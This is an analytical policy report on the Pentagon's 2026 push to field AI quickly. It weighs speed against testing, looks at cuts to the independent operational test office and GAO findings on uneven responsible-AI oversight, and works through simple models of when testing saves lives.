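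None of the required figures is an error rate. A measure of mission impact could reflect reliability, since a system that fails often is less useful, but Hegseth left the details to CDAO. Usage is a poor substitute for an error rate because people keep using software when they can't see its mistakes. Until it killed someone, a rare and serious fault like the one that led a Patriot battery to shoot down a British Tornado would not affect any of the monthly figures.

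The strategy also requires suppliers to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". If three suppliers each released a model every two months, testers would receive 18 new models a year, or one about every 20 days. They could rerun a stored set of questions on each model within hours. Trials with real users take longer and would overlap, so testers would have to choose which models to put through them.

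Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the Pentagon must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. In a speech about the strategy, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said, "we are blowing up these barriers." A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute.

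The power to waive matters a great deal for AI because most of the rules on testing it are policy rather than law. The law protects the operational tests of major weapon programmes, but no comparable law appears to protect the secret test images that the Pentagon's manual requires for software like Project Maven's. The board might use its power only to remove duplicate approvals, which would do no harm, but there appears to be no public list of what it has waived.

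The strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "responsible AI". The term used to refer to how the department put its 2020 ethical principles into practice. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth asked instead for models without "ideological 'tuning'" and for contracts that allow any lawful use. The demand for such contracts led to the break with Anthropic. Gizmodo reported that in his speech he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

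"Truthful" overlaps with reliability, since a model that invents a fuel figure is neither truthful nor reliable. But nothing in the new definition corresponds to governability. Software that nobody can switch off could meet the definition if it was accurate, secure and lawful. Hegseth also ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memo, so older guidance that covers shutdown and monitoring may not last.

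### The argument for moving fast

Hegseth's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean that a system pursues the aims its developers or users intend, which is close to steerability. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that in the speech he made the same comparison just after complaining about committees that take months or years. He may therefore partly have meant agreement among offices. The technical meaning is more natural in an AI strategy, and it makes the claim far more serious.

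The best argument for the claim is that delay does harm. If a new system would protect soldiers from drones, some soldiers will die while testers finish their work. Hegseth called the current situation "a dangerous game with potentially fatal consequences", DefenseScoop (2026) reported. An enemy that fields its own AI sooner also gains experience sooner, and some of that lead may be hard to make up.

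Using a system in the field also tests it, in some ways better than a test range can. Soldiers use equipment in ways its designers didn't expect, and a real enemy invents countermeasures that testers would not think of. Hegseth wants feedback from operators "within days not years" and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. Project Maven improved in roughly this way when US forces used it to help Ukraine.

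A simple model shows when this argument succeeds. Suppose a system for shooting down drones saves B lives a month, but a fault in it costs H lives a month until users find and fix it, L months after fielding. Testing the system first would take T months and remove a fraction f of the harm. Waiting gives up B × T lives, while testing saves f × H × L. Fielding the system immediately is therefore better if

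B × T > f × H × L.

Let the system save 5 lives a month, and let three months of testing remove 80 percent of the harm.

| Fault | Lives lost by waiting | Lives saved by testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 life a month, fixed after 6 months | 15 | 4.8 | Field now |
| Costs 1 life a month, fixed after 24 months | 15 | 19.2 | Test first |
| Costs 6 lives a month, fixed after 6 months | 15 | 28.8 | Test first |

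Hegseth is right about a minor fault if users fix it within six months, but wrong if it goes unnoticed for two years, even with the same system and enemy. A fault that causes six deaths a month makes the system worse than having no system until someone repairs it. Treating field use as a test therefore makes monitoring more important, because someone has to record each failure, trace its cause and get it fixed.

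Nobody knows H in advance, and estimating it is one of the main reasons to test. B is also close to zero for many weapons in peacetime, when there is no enemy to shoot at them or reveal their weaknesses. Hegseth could reply that a war may start with little warning and troops need to know their tools by then. That is a good reason to give them early versions to train with, but not to trust those versions in combat without testing them.

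In a November 2025 speech on buying weapons, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Acquisition risk includes wasting money on a project that fails, and accepting more of it can be sensible. But if the Pentagon skips a test to save time, any fault the test would have caught becomes an operational risk, because troops will discover it in use.

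Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who ran Project Maven when Google left it, said in February 2026 that large language models were not ready for national security settings, especially fully autonomous weapons. His warning is most convincing for weapons, where H could be very large. It is harder to apply to a model that drafts travel forms, since its mistakes would not kill anyone.

### The cut to the operational test office

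Hegseth ordered the cut to the office of the Pentagon's independent test director on May 27, 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within seven days, and estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

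Sources differ on the number of civilian staff before the cut. A defence official put it at 82, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89.

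| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had grown by half since June, but it still had only about half as many posts as before the cut. The cyber team had almost recovered, while the land warfare team had lost about three quarters of its posts. The office had also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, as Military Times reported, even though the Pentagon was trying to field AI faster.

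The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The office removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The workload still grew from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly four, according to GAO's breakdown.

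Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, sometimes in areas they didn't know well. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, which covers jamming. Testers need to understand jamming to judge a drone that may lose its link. Ending a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

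The cut weakened the Pentagon's independent check on operational testing. The Army, Navy and Air Force still have their own test organisations, which plan and run the tests, while the director's office checks whether those tests are good enough. The Patriot shoot-downs show why an independent check is useful. The Army had learned from its tests that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles, and fielded it anyway.

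Fast-track programmes get even less scrutiny. The Pentagon uses a route called the middle tier of acquisition to prototype and field weapons quickly, and the law does not explicitly put these programmes under the director's oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such programmes. GAO reported that the office's staff worried the services could choose the fast route partly to avoid operational tests, but it did not say that any service had done so.

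GAO found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a weapon to which this had happened. That is only slightly reassuring, because such faults can take years to appear and fewer testers will document fewer of them. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, said "No testers, no failures" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, a sarcastic comment on how well contractors would do without an independent judge.

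Members of Congress pressed for an explanation of the cut in a letter of August 12, 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They complained that the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify it and had missed a deadline to report on its effects. The office's unclassified annual reports on the weapons it has tested had also disappeared from its website by July 31. Congress had already passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The legislators asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports.

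### The 2021 tenets and the toolkit

The Pentagon's policy on responsible AI goes back to a memo of May 2021 by Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense. She reaffirmed the 2020 principles, including "reliable" and "governable", and set out six tenets for applying them:

- Governance: bodies and procedures that oversee AI and hold people accountable for it.
- Warfighter trust: training, testing and real-time monitoring, so that troops know when they can rely on a system.
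- Product and acquisition life cycle: tools and guidance for managing risk from design to retirement.
- Requirements validation: responsible AI written into what the military asks a system to do.
- Responsible AI ecosystem: cooperation with industry, universities and allies.
- AI workforce: enough people with the right skills.

The tenets are about how the Pentagon organises its work, so they include no tests for a drone or a language model. The tenet on requirements probably matters most for reliability, because testers judge a system against its written requirements. For example, testers do not have to check that a drone stops within two seconds of an order unless the requirements include it.

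GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Pentagon divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort in 2022 and assigned each to an office. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 were still unfinished. The plan's stated purpose was partly to speed up adoption, on the theory that troops hesitate to use AI they don't trust, so well-tested AI would spread faster. Hegseth's strategy instead treats caution mainly as a cause of delay.

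CDAO published a Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023 to help project teams apply the principles. Teams can choose whether to use the toolkit, a website that guides them through an assessment from the first idea to use in service. A team building a patrol drone, for instance, would identify loss of the radio link as a risk, write a specific requirement to address it, choose a test for that requirement, record the result and plan how to monitor the drone after fielding.

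The tenets are not binding the way a formal Pentagon instruction is. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR. She added that the people building AI for the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important. But a project manager with a monthly speed target can expect the boss to ask about that rather than about a voluntary checklist.

### What ten officials told the auditors

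GAO published its review of responsible AI on October 14, 2026, after surveying ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts as the five military services under the Pentagon, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

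| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Had the team identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Were the project's requirements aligned with the tenets? | 4 said they were not |
| Will anyone monitor the system's outputs continuously after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

The answers from the four officials who reported no risks may be more worrying than those from the six who did report risks. Any AI system used in military operations has some risks, so a team that has found none has probably not looked hard enough yet. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain several of the answers.

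The answers about monitoring are more troubling in light of Hegseth's argument. If the Pentagon tests systems by fielding them, it needs to know beforehand who will record the failures. An official who "doesn't know" might not have been told of an existing plan, but that would mean the plan had not reached someone close enough to the project to answer questions about it.

All ten projects had taken at least one step towards the governance tenet, and nine of the ten organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance. But the Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where many of the most sensitive projects are. The Air Force said that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models, which makes it harder for testers to predict where a model is likely to fail.

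Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). If GAO had chosen its ten at random, three uncertain answers about monitoring would be consistent with a true share of such answers from about 7 to 65 percent, or roughly 25 to 250 of the 378 uses. GAO did not design its sample to represent the department, so even that range doesn't strictly apply.

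Four officials working on AI for major parts of the military reported requirements that did not follow the Pentagon's own policy. Even a sample this small can show that a problem exists, however many other officials would have agreed. The survey did not test the systems, so the finding relies on the officials' own accounts. Software could work well or poorly regardless of how many tenets the project satisfied on paper.

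GAO collected the survey answers between June 12 and August 14, 2025, about five months before Hegseth signed his strategy. The answers show that oversight was uneven before he told the Pentagon to move faster, but they cannot show whether the strategy weakened it.

CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which was meant to help, had authority for ten posts, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials said the office was unlikely to fill the rest while it was restructuring. A council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, four parts of the Pentagon had problems that they thought the council could have helped with.

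In August 2025 the Pentagon demoted CDAO, whose head had reported directly to the deputy secretary, by making the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth later put the same under secretary in charge of setting up the Barrier Removal Board. It is useful that one person can now quickly settle disputes between speed and assurance, but that person also has a mandate to go faster.

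GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council, with roles and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email but had carried out neither by October 22, and it did not tell NPR when it would. Eight days is too short to judge the response, but agreeing to address the shortage is hard to reconcile with officials' view that they were unlikely to hire anyone.

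### Whether testing causes the delay

In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major Pentagon weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from about 10 years in 2019. Programme managers often attribute delays to problems that appear during testing.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) offers a different explanation. Its auditors called testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it reveals earlier problems. Programmes start with optimistic assumptions about cost, schedule and performance, and the schedule slips years later when a test proves those assumptions wrong. Removing the test would avoid the delay but leave the fault in the weapon.

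Officials from nearly half of the eight programmes the auditors examined had not asked testers for advice when drawing up the plan for buying the weapon. This can cause delays that later look like the testers' fault. Air Force testers depend on programme offices to write access to a contractor's data and computer models into the contract. When the office forgets, negotiating for them has sometimes taken an extra year. Navy testers said that managers have little reason to contact them early and that many postpone testing while they deal with other problems.

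Suppose a drone's navigation software fails whenever an enemy jams satellite signals, and fixing it means adding a second sensor. If testers jam an early prototype, engineers can change the drawings in a few weeks. If they first try jamming after the factory has built 500 drones, the fix may mean opening every one, finding room for the sensor and repeating the flight tests. The jamming test takes the same time whenever it is done, but it seems to delay the programme only when it is done late.

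GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in short cycles and asking users for feedback throughout. It also wanted testers to have "digital twins", computer models of individual weapons that engineers update with data from the real ones. Much of this resembles what Hegseth wants, including rapid updates and constant contact with operators. The main difference is that GAO would make testers part of the design team, while Hegseth's strategy groups testing with the obstacles.

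In written comments in November 2025, the Pentagon and the Navy objected that a draft of the GAO report unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to and clarified the text. Two months later, Hegseth listed testing among the blockers. The positions are compatible if he meant slow approvals and paperwork rather than the tests themselves, but the strategy doesn't make that distinction.

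GAO's evidence is also limited because its report covers weapons in general rather than AI, and takes its standard of good practice from commercial companies, whose products generally don't have to withstand enemy jamming. GAO also did not estimate what its recommendations would cost and save, although the Pentagon asked it to. So the report shows convincingly that late testing causes some delays, but not how much time earlier testing would save.

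The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation was for the Navy to write agreements with users on how they would give feedback during testing. By August 2026 the Pentagon had carried out none of the 13, according to the legislators' letter.

### Where speed and reliability really conflict

Better organisation can't remove every delay, because some evidence takes time to collect. A detector that has to work in snow needs to be tested on images of snow, because otherwise engineers can only guess how it will perform there. In July, they may have to wait for those images or look for them in another hemisphere.

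Assurance also takes money that could be spent on weapons. The $300 million that Hegseth expected to save each year on the test office could buy the Navy seven of its new drone ships, at about $40 million each. Test ranges are limited too. A trial with live warheads and strong jamming needs a large empty area that other programmes usually can't use at the same time, so giving one drone more trials may delay trials of another.

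The most direct sacrifice is to withhold a feature that might work. Commanders could field a loitering munition with its automatic target selection switched off until testing is finished. Until then, an enemy could stop some attacks by jamming its link to the operator, and soldiers those attacks would have protected might die. If the feature later proves to have been safe all along, a fair account of testing has to include any such deaths.

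In other cases there is no tradeoff between speed and reliability, because a weapon so unreliable that its own side has to restrict its use adds little capability, however quickly it is fielded. After the second Patriot shoot-down, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without permission, which effectively removed them from the fight.

Testing makes even a mediocre weapon more useful without improving it, because its users learn how often it works and can plan accordingly. Suppose a drone hits its target 60 percent of the time and each attack is independent. A commander who knows this can send four drones and have about a 97 percent chance of at least one hit. If the supplier has promised 90 percent and nobody has checked, the commander might send two, expecting a 99 percent chance of at least one hit when the real chance is 84 percent.

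President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, calls for both rapid adoption and assurance. The two are compatible for low-stakes work, where a quick automated test may be enough. They are harder to reconcile for weapons and targeting, especially with a smaller test office and a Responsible AI Division that had filled three of its ten posts.

The Pentagon could ease the conflict by receiving a new model quickly but approving it for each task separately. Planners could use the model to summarise documents within 30 days, but it could not send messages or change records. Testers could then allow it to do more as they gathered evidence, and an application that ranks targets might wait another six months. This would meet Hegseth's deadline, though a monthly chart of deployment speed would not show how much work remained.
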